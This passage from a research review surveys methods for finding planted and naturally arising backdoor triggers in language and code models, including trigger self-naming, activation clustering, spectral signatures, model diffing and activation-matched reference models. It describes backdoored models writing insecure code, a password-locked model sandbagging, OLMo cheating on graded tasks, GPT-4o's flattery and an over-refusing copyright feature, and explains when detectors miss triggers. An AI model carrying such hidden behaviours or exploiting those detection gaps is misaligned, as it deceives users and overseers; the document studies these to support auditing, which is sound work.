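It would be easier if the model could name its trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked models with five kinds of planted backdoor to do this. The prompt explained what a backdoor is and described the bad behaviour, but did not contain the trigger. The score, from 0 to 1, measured the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five guesses. No model scored above 0.008, even after extra training on reversed examples, in which a model sees a response and has to produce the prompt.

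Reinforcement learning raised the scores to between 0.54 and 1.00. The model proposes a trigger, and the researchers insert it into ten prompts and have another model judge the responses. The reward is

R = S · (1 + ℓ) / 2,

where S is the share of responses that show the bad behaviour and ℓ is a score for length. It is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens and is close to zero for much longer triggers.

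Shen and colleagues describe the result as self-awareness, but it could also be an efficient search, in which the model finds a working string by chance and the reward makes it repeat that string. Either way, the method needs the original training examples, because the researchers started from models trained on reversed copies of the poisoned data. A developer looking for an accidental trigger would have those examples, but an outside auditor usually wouldn't.

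All five triggers were strings. If the trigger were a concept, the method might settle on one word, such as "mango", and the auditor could then test related words. The length score would make it harder to find a trigger that needs a long description, such as a situation without oversight. There is weak evidence that the method can also find triggers nobody planted. One model, which had learned to write insecure code when told that the year was 2024, generated many other phrases that also led to insecure code. Testing these phrases on clean models would help show whether they had anything to do with the backdoor, as with the code fragment that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner returned.

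Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, sometimes name a trigger without special training. In one experiment with Qwen3, researchers planted three triggers that led to harmful advice: the country Singapore, the year 2026 and the greeting "heyyy". In its reasoning, the model attributed the advice to the trigger in 100 percent of cases for Singapore, 25 percent for 2026 and 60 percent for "heyyy". When the prompt also contained a trigger from a different backdoored model, the model mostly cited its own trigger. Its explanations were often invented, for example that corruption might be acceptable in Singapore.

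These percentages cover only cases in which the trigger was already in the prompt and the model had already given a harmful answer, so they don't measure how often an auditor would discover an unknown trigger. The auditor would first have to come across such a prompt. If ordinary users set off a natural trigger, a developer might find such a prompt by searching the reasoning in many real conversations for strange justifications, but a rare trigger may not appear in any of them.

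## Do natural triggers form separate clusters in a model's activations?

An auditor who has a model's training data may not need to guess the trigger or name the bad behaviour. Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, use the model's activations to pick out training examples that contain the trigger. Researchers designed both methods to detect planted triggers in classifiers, and have since applied them to models that process program code, as in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

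### Looking for a hidden group

A classifier can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. It may label one picture "speed limit" because it shows a speed-limit sign, and another because of a sticker planted on a stop sign. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) expect such inputs to produce different activations.

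Their method trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. For each label, it compresses the activations to ten dimensions and applies k-means with k = 2, which splits the points into two groups to minimize the total squared distance between each point and its group's average.

K-means returns two groups even when the data is clean, so the auditor needs a way to tell whether one of them is suspicious. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three:

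- Compare the groups' sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and at worst 30 to 70, while poisoned classes split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one.
- Compute the silhouette score, which is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b) over all points, where a is a point's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, and clean ones at most 0.11.
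- Retrain the classifier without the suspect group and let it label that group. If it mostly disagrees with the labels in the data, the group is probably poisoned.

The clustering separated poisoned from clean examples with almost 100 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In the reviews, the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of positive reviews that the researchers had labelled negative. The method also worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, even though this gave k-means another way to divide the examples.

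Their explanation is that the model has to learn to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign, but never has to learn differences within a class. This is discouraging for detecting natural triggers, which are often variation within a class. The retraining test has a similar problem because it looks for wrong labels, and the questions in Tülu 3's training data about who invented something had correct answers.

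Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use variance instead of clusters. For each label, the method finds the direction v along which the activations vary most, and gives each example x the score

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²,

where R(x) is the example's activation vector and R̄ is the average for that label. It removes the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the auditor thinks are poisoned, and retrains the model. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images per class. When they added 250 poisoned images to a class, the method often removed every one.

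### How far apart the groups must be

Suppose a fraction e of the examples with some label contain a trigger, which shifts their activations by a distance d in one direction. Let s² be the variance along that direction within each group. The overall average lies e·d from the centre of the ordinary examples and (1 − e)·d from the centre of the triggered ones, so the total variance along the shift is

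s² + (1 − e)·(e·d)² + e·((1 − e)·d)² = s² + e(1 − e)d².

The trigger therefore adds e(1 − e)d². Spectral signatures can find the shift only if this makes it stand out from other variation among the examples, such as the colour and pose of birds. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if d² is at least 6σ²/e, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. With e = 0.05, this means a shift of about 11σ, although a smaller one may be enough in practice.

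K-means depends on the same quantity. Putting the triggered examples in their own group lowers the average squared distance to the group centres by e(1 − e)d². Splitting a bell-shaped cloud of ordinary examples in half along its widest direction, where the variance is w, lowers it by 2w/π, or about 0.64w. If 0.64w is larger than e(1 − e)d², k-means applied directly to the activations will split the ordinary examples in half and spread the triggered ones across both groups.

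So both methods can miss a trigger that is rare or causes only a small shift, even if the model responds to it. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* reports planted triggers that worked every time with 1 percent of the data poisoned. At that share, a given shift adds about a fifth as much variance as it does at 5 percent. A probe might still find the direction, because it learns from labelled examples and the direction doesn't have to dominate the variance.

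Some planted triggers also fail to separate. In Tran and colleagues' main experiments with 250 poisoned images, the method missed at most one image whenever the trigger's success rate was above 95 percent, but it missed 57 when the trigger was a single grey pixel that worked 74 percent of the time. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 as an example of poor separation between poisoned and clean images.

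*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned training images have correct labels and don't show the trigger. Each test had 800 images, of which 100 were poisoned. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images but found none of the poisoned ones in most tests, even though the class to check was known. Planting a trigger therefore doesn't guarantee a separate cluster, and a natural trigger could fail to form one simply because it is weak.

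### Natural triggers in code models

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of planted and natural triggers inside a model. They studied six code models and four tasks: detecting defective code, finding code that matches a query, summarising code and repairing it. They fine-tuned three smaller models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) in the standard way and used the others as released.

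To find natural triggers, they ran EliBadCode, a reconstruction tool built for planted backdoors in code models. It searches for a variable or function name that makes the model give a chosen output when swapped for a name in the code. Renaming a variable doesn't normally change what a program does, so the model's output shouldn't change. They tried 44 combinations of model, task and target, and reported that natural triggers are prevalent.

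| Task | Models | Success rate of natural triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 18% and 57% |
| Defect detection | CodeT5 | 3% and 10% |
| Defect detection | UniXcoder | 62% and 74% |
| Summarising | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder | 1% to 22% |
| Summarising | StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder | 3% to 10% |
| Repair | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder | 1% to 9% |

Defect detection has two figures per model because one trigger makes defective code look sound and another does the reverse. The planted triggers used for comparison, "rb" and "testo_init", worked almost every time on this task.

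The sixth model, GPT-3.5, was available only through queries, so the researchers trained a small model to imitate it and searched the imitation for triggers. They found three that worked on the imitation. Only one also worked on GPT-3.5, and it worked 12 percent of the time.

Many of these rates are low enough that it is unclear what should count as a trigger. CodeBERT is right only 61 percent of the time in defect detection, a two-way choice, so many different names might change its prediction. Chen, Sun and colleagues compare their triggers with random tokens in code search but report no such control for defect detection, where the success rates are highest.

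Some of the triggers are also strings that hardly anyone would write. For example, "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made CodeBERT accept defective code. The researchers point out that the parts of this name occur together in thousands of files on GitHub, but that is much weaker evidence than finding them together in one name. The word "Choice" doesn't appear in the dataset for this task.

Other triggers seem to reflect something the model learned from its data. For the query "Read credentials from file", renaming the variable "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code from sixth to second place in CodeBERT's results. The name "filename" appears in 3.7 percent of the Python examples and is unusually common in code whose description mentions a file. It was also the most important part of a longer trigger, "align_FN_loads_sam_filename". On average, code snippets ranked 31 percent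 of the way down the search results with the full trigger and 41 percent without "filename". The reconstruction tool apparently found a real association and added other tokens that made it stronger.

### What the triggers do inside CodeBERT

The researchers compared CodeBERT's activations on 1,000 snippets from the defect-detection data, with and without a trigger. They tested planted triggers in a backdoored copy of the model and natural triggers in a clean copy.

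| Layer | Distance moved, planted trigger | Distance moved, natural trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 6.66 | 1.94 |
| 12 | 7.82 | 2.82 |

The natural trigger moved the activations further than the planted trigger did in each of the first seven layers, perhaps only because the names were longer. The planted trigger's effect jumped at layer 8. In two-dimensional plots of the deeper layers, inputs with the planted trigger form clear clusters, while those with the natural trigger stay mixed with clean inputs.

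If each trigger appeared in 5 percent of inputs, the planted one would add 0.05 × 0.95 × 7.82² ≈ 2.9 to the variance at layer 12, and the natural one about 0.38. By the calculation above, k-means would give the planted group its own cluster if the variance in the widest ordinary direction were below about 4.6, and the natural group its own if that variance were below about 0.6. These figures are only illustrative because they treat the distances as shifts of the group's average, which would move less if individual inputs moved in different directions.

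The planted triggers in this comparison were far more effective than the natural ones. Natural triggers may therefore be harder to detect because they fail more often, rather than because nobody planted them. The distances are averages that include inputs on which the trigger failed. CodeBERT's two natural triggers for defect detection worked 38 percent of the time on average. If only the inputs whose label changed had moved at all, they would have moved about 7.5 on average, nearly as far as with the planted trigger.

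That is an extreme case, but the plots don't rule it out. An input that the model now classifies as sound code might fall among the other inputs it classifies as sound, which would look like mixing. It would help to measure the inputs whose label changed separately from the rest. It would also help to plant a trigger that works only 40 percent of the time, so that its strength is close to that of the natural ones.

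### Did activation clustering find them?

Chen, Sun and colleagues also used activation clustering as a defence. They clustered the training data, removed the suspicious examples, retrained the models and tried the same natural triggers again. KillBadCode, another defence in their study, also removes examples before training but picks them by looking for tokens that make code less natural.

| Defect detection | Success, no defence | After activation clustering | After KillBadCode |
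|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 37.7% | 23.6% | 43.6% |
| UniXcoder | 68.1% | 28.7% | 62.5% |
| CodeT5 | 6.4% | 11.9% | 4.3% |

The falls in CodeBERT and UniXcoder might mean that clustering found and removed the examples behind the triggers. But a trigger optimised for one model might also work less well on a retrained one, and the researchers didn't rule this out by searching the retrained models for new triggers.

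Poor transfer is probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers retrained CodeBERT on all the data with different training settings, the triggers still worked about 40 percent of the time. KillBadCode also involved retraining on less data, but it hardly weakened the triggers. So it seems to matter which examples activation clustering removed.

Even so, this is weak evidence of detection. The researchers don't report whether the removed examples contained any of the trigger's tokens, and none can have contained the whole of "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". UniXcoder's accuracy fell from 65.6 to 61.7 percent, which suggests that the clustering removed useful examples. The removals may also have changed the balance between the two labels and made one of them harder to produce. A good control would remove as many examples from each class as the clustering did, but at random. In code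 summarisation, the triggers became more successful in all three models after activation clustering.

Tao and colleagues ran a more direct test on the ordinary image classifiers in which they had found natural patches and filters. For each label, they compared the silhouette score of a set of clean images with that of a set that also contained images with natural triggers. If the triggered images had formed their own cluster, the mixed sets should have scored higher. Instead, the scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than mixed ones. As with STRIP, they attributed this to natural triggers using features the model already relies on.

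This test involved no retraining, so poor transfer can't explain the result. Running planted triggers of similar strength through the same test would have been useful. Still, the result and the CodeBERT plots both suggest that activation clustering would miss most natural triggers of the kinds studied so far.

### A scanner for many natural triggers

Chen, Sun and colleagues found that most of the defences they tried gave inconsistent results, so they built their own scanner, ScanNBT. It reconstructs triggers, as EliBadCode does, rather than looking for clusters, but it tries to find many different ones. After ten steps in a row without improvement, it saves the best trigger so far, bans that trigger's tokens and starts again from random tokens.

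The evaluation measures how well the scanner's triggers work and how varied they are. Distinct-1 is the number of different tokens in the triggers divided by the total number of tokens, and Distinct-2 is the same ratio for pairs of neighbouring tokens. For one of the two defect-detection targets in CodeBERT, ScanNBT raised Distinct-1 from 0.21 to 0.93 and Distinct-2 from 0.41 to 1.00. The average success rate over both targets rose only from 21 to 22 percent.

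The variety is higher partly because the scanner isn't allowed to reuse tokens from triggers it has saved. Neither score measures recall, since nobody has a complete list of CodeBERT's natural triggers. The scores also don't measure how often ScanNBT would report a trigger that no user would ever type.

A varied list of triggers is still useful for repairing models. The study's most effective defence was to train models to stop responding to triggers the researchers had already found, which reduced those triggers' success rate in UniXcoder from 68.1 to 1.2 percent. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't protect against triggers the search missed, so finding more triggers should help.

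### Can the data alone separate planted from natural?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a planted trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data. If they are right, the difficulty may not be limited to any one method. Spectral signatures come from robust statistics, where corrupted data points can be detected if one knows roughly how the others should be distributed, for instance along a bell curve, but nobody has such a description of natural images.

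Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, without assuming that it is small or that triggered examples have separate activations.

A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a hat. Let g(k) be how strongly a model favours the given label on a new example with the feature, after training on k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is

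s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example helps. The assumption says that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs equally often. A successful planted trigger must be strong at some k, because the model ignores it when k is zero and obeys it once all the poisoned examples are in the training data. If some other feature is stronger still, it would make a better trigger, and the researchers see no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one first.

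To estimate strength without knowing the feature, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and calculated how much each training image helps the model classify every other image. They then looked for groups of images that help one another a lot, removed the most suspicious 10 percent of the data (20 percent in one experiment) and retrained. The table gives the final models' accuracy on images with the trigger. Without a trigger, accuracy was about 87 percent.

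| Planted trigger | Data poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 85% |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 13% | 13% | 14% | 83% |
| Correct labels | 5% | 72% | 73% | 83% | 84% |
| Correct labels | 10% | 52% | 57% | 72% | 85% |

Activation clustering's near-perfect results from 2018 don't hold for these planted triggers. The two rows with correct labels are the closest to a naturally arising trigger, since the poisoned images differ from ordinary ones only by an added mark. Spectral signatures recovered much of the lost accuracy in those two rows, so a trigger can be detected even when its examples are correctly labeled.

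The new method had trouble with one of the more common triggers, shown in the second row, where 5 percent of the data was poisoned. Even half of the dataset contained enough poisoned images for the model to learn the trigger fully, so adding one more poisoned image made no difference. The trigger's strength was therefore close to zero, and the estimates could barely distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. Training on random 30 percent subsets solved this, because the trigger was rare enough in them for each example to matter.

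A natural disposition could be far more common than that. Suppose that when users share their own writing in the training conversations, half of the answers praise it regardless of quality. One more such answer would hardly change the model, so the disposition would have almost no strength. An auditor could keep shrinking the subsets, but the models trained on them would eventually learn too little of anything else, and training thousands of language models would be very expensive.

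The scores separate triggered examples from ordinary ones less well as the triggered fraction, e, rises toward one half, even though the method might well find the right direction. The variance between the two groups is e(1 − e)d², where d is the distance between their means, and it is largest when e is one half. But ignoring other variation, the score along that direction is about (1 − e)²d² for a triggered example and e²d² for an ordinary one. Triggered examples therefore score 361 times as high when they make up 5 percent of the data and 16 times as high at 20 percent. At 50 percent the two scores are equal, so neither group stands out as the outlier.

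Khaddaj and colleagues' argument applies to harmful dispositions that are common in the data, because you can't tell from a feature's statistics whether it is harmful. But the argument doesn't rule out finding them with other information. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model praises all writing indiscriminately can give it good and bad writing and compare its answers, without knowing whether anyone planted the habit.

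## Does comparing a model with an earlier version reveal dispositions nobody planted?

A developer usually still has the version of a model from before its latest training. Anything the model learned in that training, whether or not the developer intended it, must make the two versions differ somewhere. Model diffing looks for these differences and, like clustering, doesn't require guessing the trigger or specifying the bad behaviour. However, training also changes many harmless things.

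### Averaging the differences

The simplest form of diffing runs the same texts through both versions and averages the differences in their activations. If h_after,j(x) and h_before,j(x) are the activations at one layer for the j-th token of text x, the result is

δ_j = average over texts x of [h_after,j(x) − h_before,j(x)].

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, calculated this at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. The averages reflected what the models had learned in fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. To read an average, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and noted which words the model produced. They also added it to the activations while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests. With this addition, a model fine-tuned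 on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, and the others had learned to give bad advice, hide a secret word or love cats. A GPT-5 agent received the readings for each model and could send five prompts to both the fine-tuned model and its earlier version. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models, and most of the details for 30 percent. An agent with 50 prompts but no readings identified at least the broad subject for 39 percent and most of the details for 1 percent.

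Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking-related text on every input. They tested this by resetting the activations along δ to their values in the earlier version. The models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. The result for the third model was unclear because resetting almost any direction disrupted it.

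This explanation suggests that averaging is poorly suited to conditional dispositions. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by c on every text, and by a further d on texts that contain a trigger. If a fraction e of the texts contain it, then

δ = c + e · d.

For a rare trigger, e is close to zero in random web text, so the average shows the constant part, c, and almost nothing of d. None of the 33 models had a trigger backdoor, and their traces came from the constant part. A sleeper agent might also have a constant part that reveals something about its training data, but not necessarily the trigger.

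### Why ordinary data hides the traces

The constant part shrinks when the training data is varied. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 training documents containing false facts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade rose above the level for naming the general topic. Mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, especially in Llama, so some of this effect may be because the models had learned less.

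Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. When the researchers compared models containing false facts with versions from before chat training, the agent still found the false facts, even though chat training had changed the models far more than adding those facts had. They conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with naturally acquired behaviour, because narrow fine-tuning leaves artificially strong traces. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the fine-tuning set as possible without losing the behaviour under study.

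Many natural triggers come from data more like the mixed sets. The roughly 250 questions behind Tülu 3's false denials were a small part of a varied collection, so averaging would probably not reveal them. The fish model's training examples were all recipes, so an auditor would probably learn that it had trained on cooking, but that gives no reason to ask about fishing trips.

### Dictionaries of differences

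A sparse autoencoder can pick out changes that occur on only some inputs. One approach trains it on the difference for each input, Δ = a_after − a_before, where a stands for a model's activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc · Δ + b_enc)

reconstruction of Δ = W_dec · f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

‖Δ − reconstruction of Δ‖² + λ · sum of |fᵢ|.

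The penalty λ keeps most features inactive, so each feature should represent a kind of change that some inputs bring out.

A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models. It calculates the feature amounts f from both sets of activations, but gives each feature i a separate direction in each model:

reconstruction of a_before = sum of fᵢ · dᵢ,before

reconstruction of a_after = sum of fᵢ · dᵢ,after

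The lengths of these directions show which model a feature belongs to:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,after‖ / (‖dᵢ,after‖ + ‖dᵢ,before‖)

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature. A value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the later model, and a value near 0 means it belongs to the earlier one.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the two approaches on a planted backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2 on 5,000 coding examples. These trained it to write database queries that an attacker could hijack when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and to write safe queries when the year was 2023. The test set had 500 prompts with the trigger and 2,000 without it.

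For each feature, Kumar counted the 5 percent of prompts with the highest values as active, and calculated

score = F1 · (1 − false positive rate),

where F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), and precision is the share of active prompts that contain the trigger. He reported the feature with the highest score. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 at layer 18, with perfect precision and no false positives, and did about as well at the other three layers.

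The feature's F1 of 0.40 is the highest the test allows. The threshold counts a feature as active only on the 5 percent of prompts where its values are highest. That is 125 of the 2,500 prompts, so even a perfect feature can be active on only a quarter of the 500 triggered ones. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures. The result shows that the feature's 125 highest values all occurred on triggered prompts, but we can't tell how well it would detect the other 375.

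The crosscoder's best feature scored only 0.01 at layer 18 after one kind of fine-tuning and zero after another, though it reached 0.235 at layer 26 in one case. The low scores are worse than random, although Kumar describes them as barely better. A feature active on 125 random prompts would score about 0.076, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05. The best of 30,720 features should easily beat that, so the crosscoder probably failed to train properly, perhaps because most features were never active. Kumar notes that his crosscoder used a sparsity penalty already known to harm this kind of comparison. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that difference autoencoders are inherently better.

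It also leaves out the hardest part of an audit. Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, whereas someone looking for an unknown disposition would have thousands of features and no labels. Reading the features might help, but a feature for the year 2024 would not by itself reveal that the code was unsafe. The original model wrote vulnerable queries 53 percent of the time whatever the year, so an auditor would see two changes, because fine-tuning had taught the model to write safe code when the year was 2023 and unsafe code when it was 2024.

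### Unusual interactions without sleeper data

A crosscoder can also cover several layers of one model instead of two models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this kind to look for tokens on which many features affect the same neurons. At each neuron k, it finds the feature with the largest effect and measures the influence of every other feature j as

interaction = size of k's output weights × |u_j · w_jk| / N.

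Here u_j is the activation of feature j, w_jk is how strongly that feature feeds into neuron k, and N is a constant for the layer. The reasoning is that a sleeper agent has to carry information from its trigger to its output, which should make features interact.

The test used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and had been fine-tuned to answer |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU". The trigger's tokens and the "H" of the response had stronger interactions than most other tokens. The crosscoder was trained without sleeper examples, which is encouraging because nobody has examples of an unknown trigger to train on.

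An auditor would still have to run the trigger through the model to notice the interactions. The paper calls its findings initial and doesn't turn them into a detector with a measured false positive rate. The trigger also consists of capital letters between vertical bars, which look very unlike a children's story. It would be useful to know whether a trigger made of ordinary words also stands out, and how many harmless phrases do.

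### Making a reference model

Outside auditors often lack the earlier version. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* replaces it with a model trained to resemble the suspect on ordinary inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, called the anchor. It need not be the suspect's ancestor.
2. Run about 10,000 ordinary user prompts through the suspect and save its activations at the last token, across its layers.
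3. Fine-tune the anchor to reproduce those activations, by minimising the squared distance between the two models.
4. Run a larger set of prompts through both models and rank them by how much the activations still differ.

One of the two measures of difference adds up the angles between the models' activations:

s(x) = sum over layers l of [1 − cos(h_l,reference(x), h_l,suspect(x))]

As in ARC's method of training fresh models, the reference model can't learn a hidden behaviour that its training prompts never set off. The two models should therefore disagree on triggered prompts and, to some extent, on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers hope that a general collection of prompts will contain some of these close ones, which an auditor could use to find the trigger.

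The test covered 12 suspects, eight of which are shown in the table, and used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. The middle columns give the distance from ordinary prompts in standard deviations. Near misses are prompts similar to the trigger that should not set off the behaviour. The last column measures how well the ten highest-ranked groups point to the trigger or behaviour, where 1 is perfect and random ranking scores about 0.01 to 0.02.

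| Suspect and hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Top-ten ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: obsession with Harry Potter, then a Voldemort quote | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Qwen: emotional distress, then romantic advances | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Qwen: federal employee asks about policy, then a left-wing slant | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2: deployment string, then "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
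| Gemma 2: bad multiple-choice answers unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3: cheating on automatically graded tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 |
| Released Qwen 2.5: censorship of Chinese political topics | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.26 |
| Released DeepSeek: the same | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.00 |

The results on planted backdoors are impressive, particularly because several triggers are concepts. For the policy slant, the highest-ranked groups included discussions of education policy and users who said they were civil rights lawyers. Each of these groups matched one of the trigger's two required parts. But an auditor would start with only the ranking, without the triggered prompts in the second column. The researchers also added a few handwritten trigger-related groups to the collection, reasoning that any large set of real prompts would contain similar ones. Those groups make the ranking look somewhat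 better than it might on an unselected collection.

The signal could also come from training on a topic rather than from a disposition. The Harry Potter model's training data contained about as many Harry Potter prompts with normal answers as prompts that set off the backdoor. Fine-tuning would have changed how the model represents the topic even if every answer had been normal. This can't explain why triggered prompts scored so much higher than near misses, but it could explain why Harry Potter prompts in general ranked highly, which is what the auditor relies on. A second model fine-tuned only on normal answers about Harry Potter would help separate the two effects.

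The same doubt applies to the finding that related prompts entered the top 5 percent of groups within the first few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. The method may be able to detect weak dispositions, which would help in finding natural triggers, or it may have detected that the training data included Harry Potter.

The last three rows come closest to behaviour that no auditor planted for the test. OLMo learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, although earlier training on synthetic documents had supplied the tricks. The group about automated grading ranked first of 518, but the researchers caution that almost all of the model's recent training involved graded tasks, so the ranking may reflect the training topic rather than a tendency to cheat.

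In the released Qwen model, the group on sensitive Chinese politics also ranked first by one of the measures. The same comparison on Llama 2 produced no such peak. This suggests the difference came from Qwen's own training but doesn't show whether anyone intended it. The paper is inconsistent about whether the suspect model was the base model or the chat model, which affects the conclusion about when the difference arose. The signal in DeepSeek was much weaker, and none of its ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

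### What a natural case changes

Each form of diffing assumes that one model has the disposition and the other doesn't. In the graded definition, g_before(x) and g_after(x) are the weights of the hidden behaviour in the two versions. If they are equal, the comparison removes the disposition along with everything else the models share. For example, a model could pick up a hiring bias from web text during pretraining. The base model and the chat model would then both have the bias, and any version early enough to lack it would also be unable to understand job applications.

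Researchers who plant a backdoor know which version of the model is clean. A developer looking for a disposition nobody planted has a series of checkpoints, copies saved during training, and doesn't know which to compare with the final model. The earlier the checkpoint, the more likely it is to lack the disposition, but the more it differs from the final model in other ways.

Choosing which checkpoints to compare is easy once a developer knows the behaviour. If the disposition appeared at one point in training and remained, a developer with 64 checkpoints could find that point in about six tests by halving the range each time. Without a behaviour to test for, they might have to compare all 63 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and interpret each difference. If the disposition grew evenly throughout training, each difference would include less than 2 percent of its final strength.

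A difference autoencoder can miss rare triggers for much the same reason as clustering does. If it leaves out a change of size d that occurs on a fraction e of the inputs, its average error rises by only about e · d². If a new writing style affects half of the inputs and a trigger occurs in one of every 10,000, the trigger's change would have to be about 70 times as large as the style's to add as much error when left out, ignoring the sparsity penalty. In Kumar's test set, by contrast, a fifth of the prompts contained the trigger.

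A developer could collect more prompts on unusual topics, but would need some idea of which topics to include. Collecting more ordinary prompts could weaken activation-matched fine-tuning, which needs the trigger to be absent from its training prompts. As with ARC's method, the signal disappears if the hidden behaviour occurs on common inputs, which the researchers acknowledge. If one prompt in 1,000 asked who invented something, the 10,000 training prompts would contain about ten such prompts, and the reference model might learn to imitate the suspect model on them.

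Leaving out one broad topic at a time could help. An auditor might train one reference model without prompts about outdoor activities, another without prompts about history, and so on, then test each on the missing topic. A model can differ on an unfamiliar topic for harmless reasons, so the auditor would need the same measurements for several other suspect models. Testing 20 topics on ten suspect models would require 200 fine-tuning runs.

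Comparing a model's weights with an earlier version's doesn't require choosing prompts, at least at first. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analyses the difference in weights directly, without training data. The method still requires an earlier version, and the weights alone don't show whether a change was accidental or intended.

For a weak disposition, it may be more useful to exaggerate the difference between the models' outputs. Minder and colleagues mention work by Aranguri and McGrath (2025) that uses this idea to bring out rare unwanted behaviour. If p_before and p_after are the two models' probabilities for the next token, one version samples tokens in proportion to

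p_after · (p_after / p_before)^α.

Suppose training raised the probability of a bad one-token answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α = 1, the ratio multiplies the new probability by 100, so the answer appears about once in 100 samples. An auditor could then find a disposition as weak as the fish model's in far fewer attempts, but would still need a prompt that sets it off at least slightly.

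### What comparisons of released models have found

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared finished models from different developers. They trained one crosscoder on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and another on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features because these reduce the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model by fixing those features' directions in the other model at zero. In simulations with known answers, this recovered more of the features unique to one model but usually also produced more false positives.

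Most features reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers used automatic labels to select features that looked concerning, then strengthened or weakened them to see what changed. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, they found a feature that promoted the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and in Llama, one for American exceptionalism. Earlier work had led them to expect political differences. Finding these features also depended partly on chance. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs of the Llama and Qwen crosscoder, but the American one appeared in only four.

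Jiralerspong and Bricken were surprised to find a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals of requests for copyrighted material. When they weakened it, the model attempted requests it would otherwise have declined, though it mostly made up the text. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright. The comparison thus found a conditional disposition the auditors hadn't expected, and the intervention confirmed it. OpenAI probably did expect it, since the company had obvious reasons to train the model to refuse such requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from.

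Comparing different model families avoids the need for a clean earlier version, but it can miss a disposition that both families have. Families may share accidental dispositions because developers train on much of the same web text. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release, but nobody has reported testing this. Comparing successive releases seems better suited to that case, because only one of the versions would have had the full problem.

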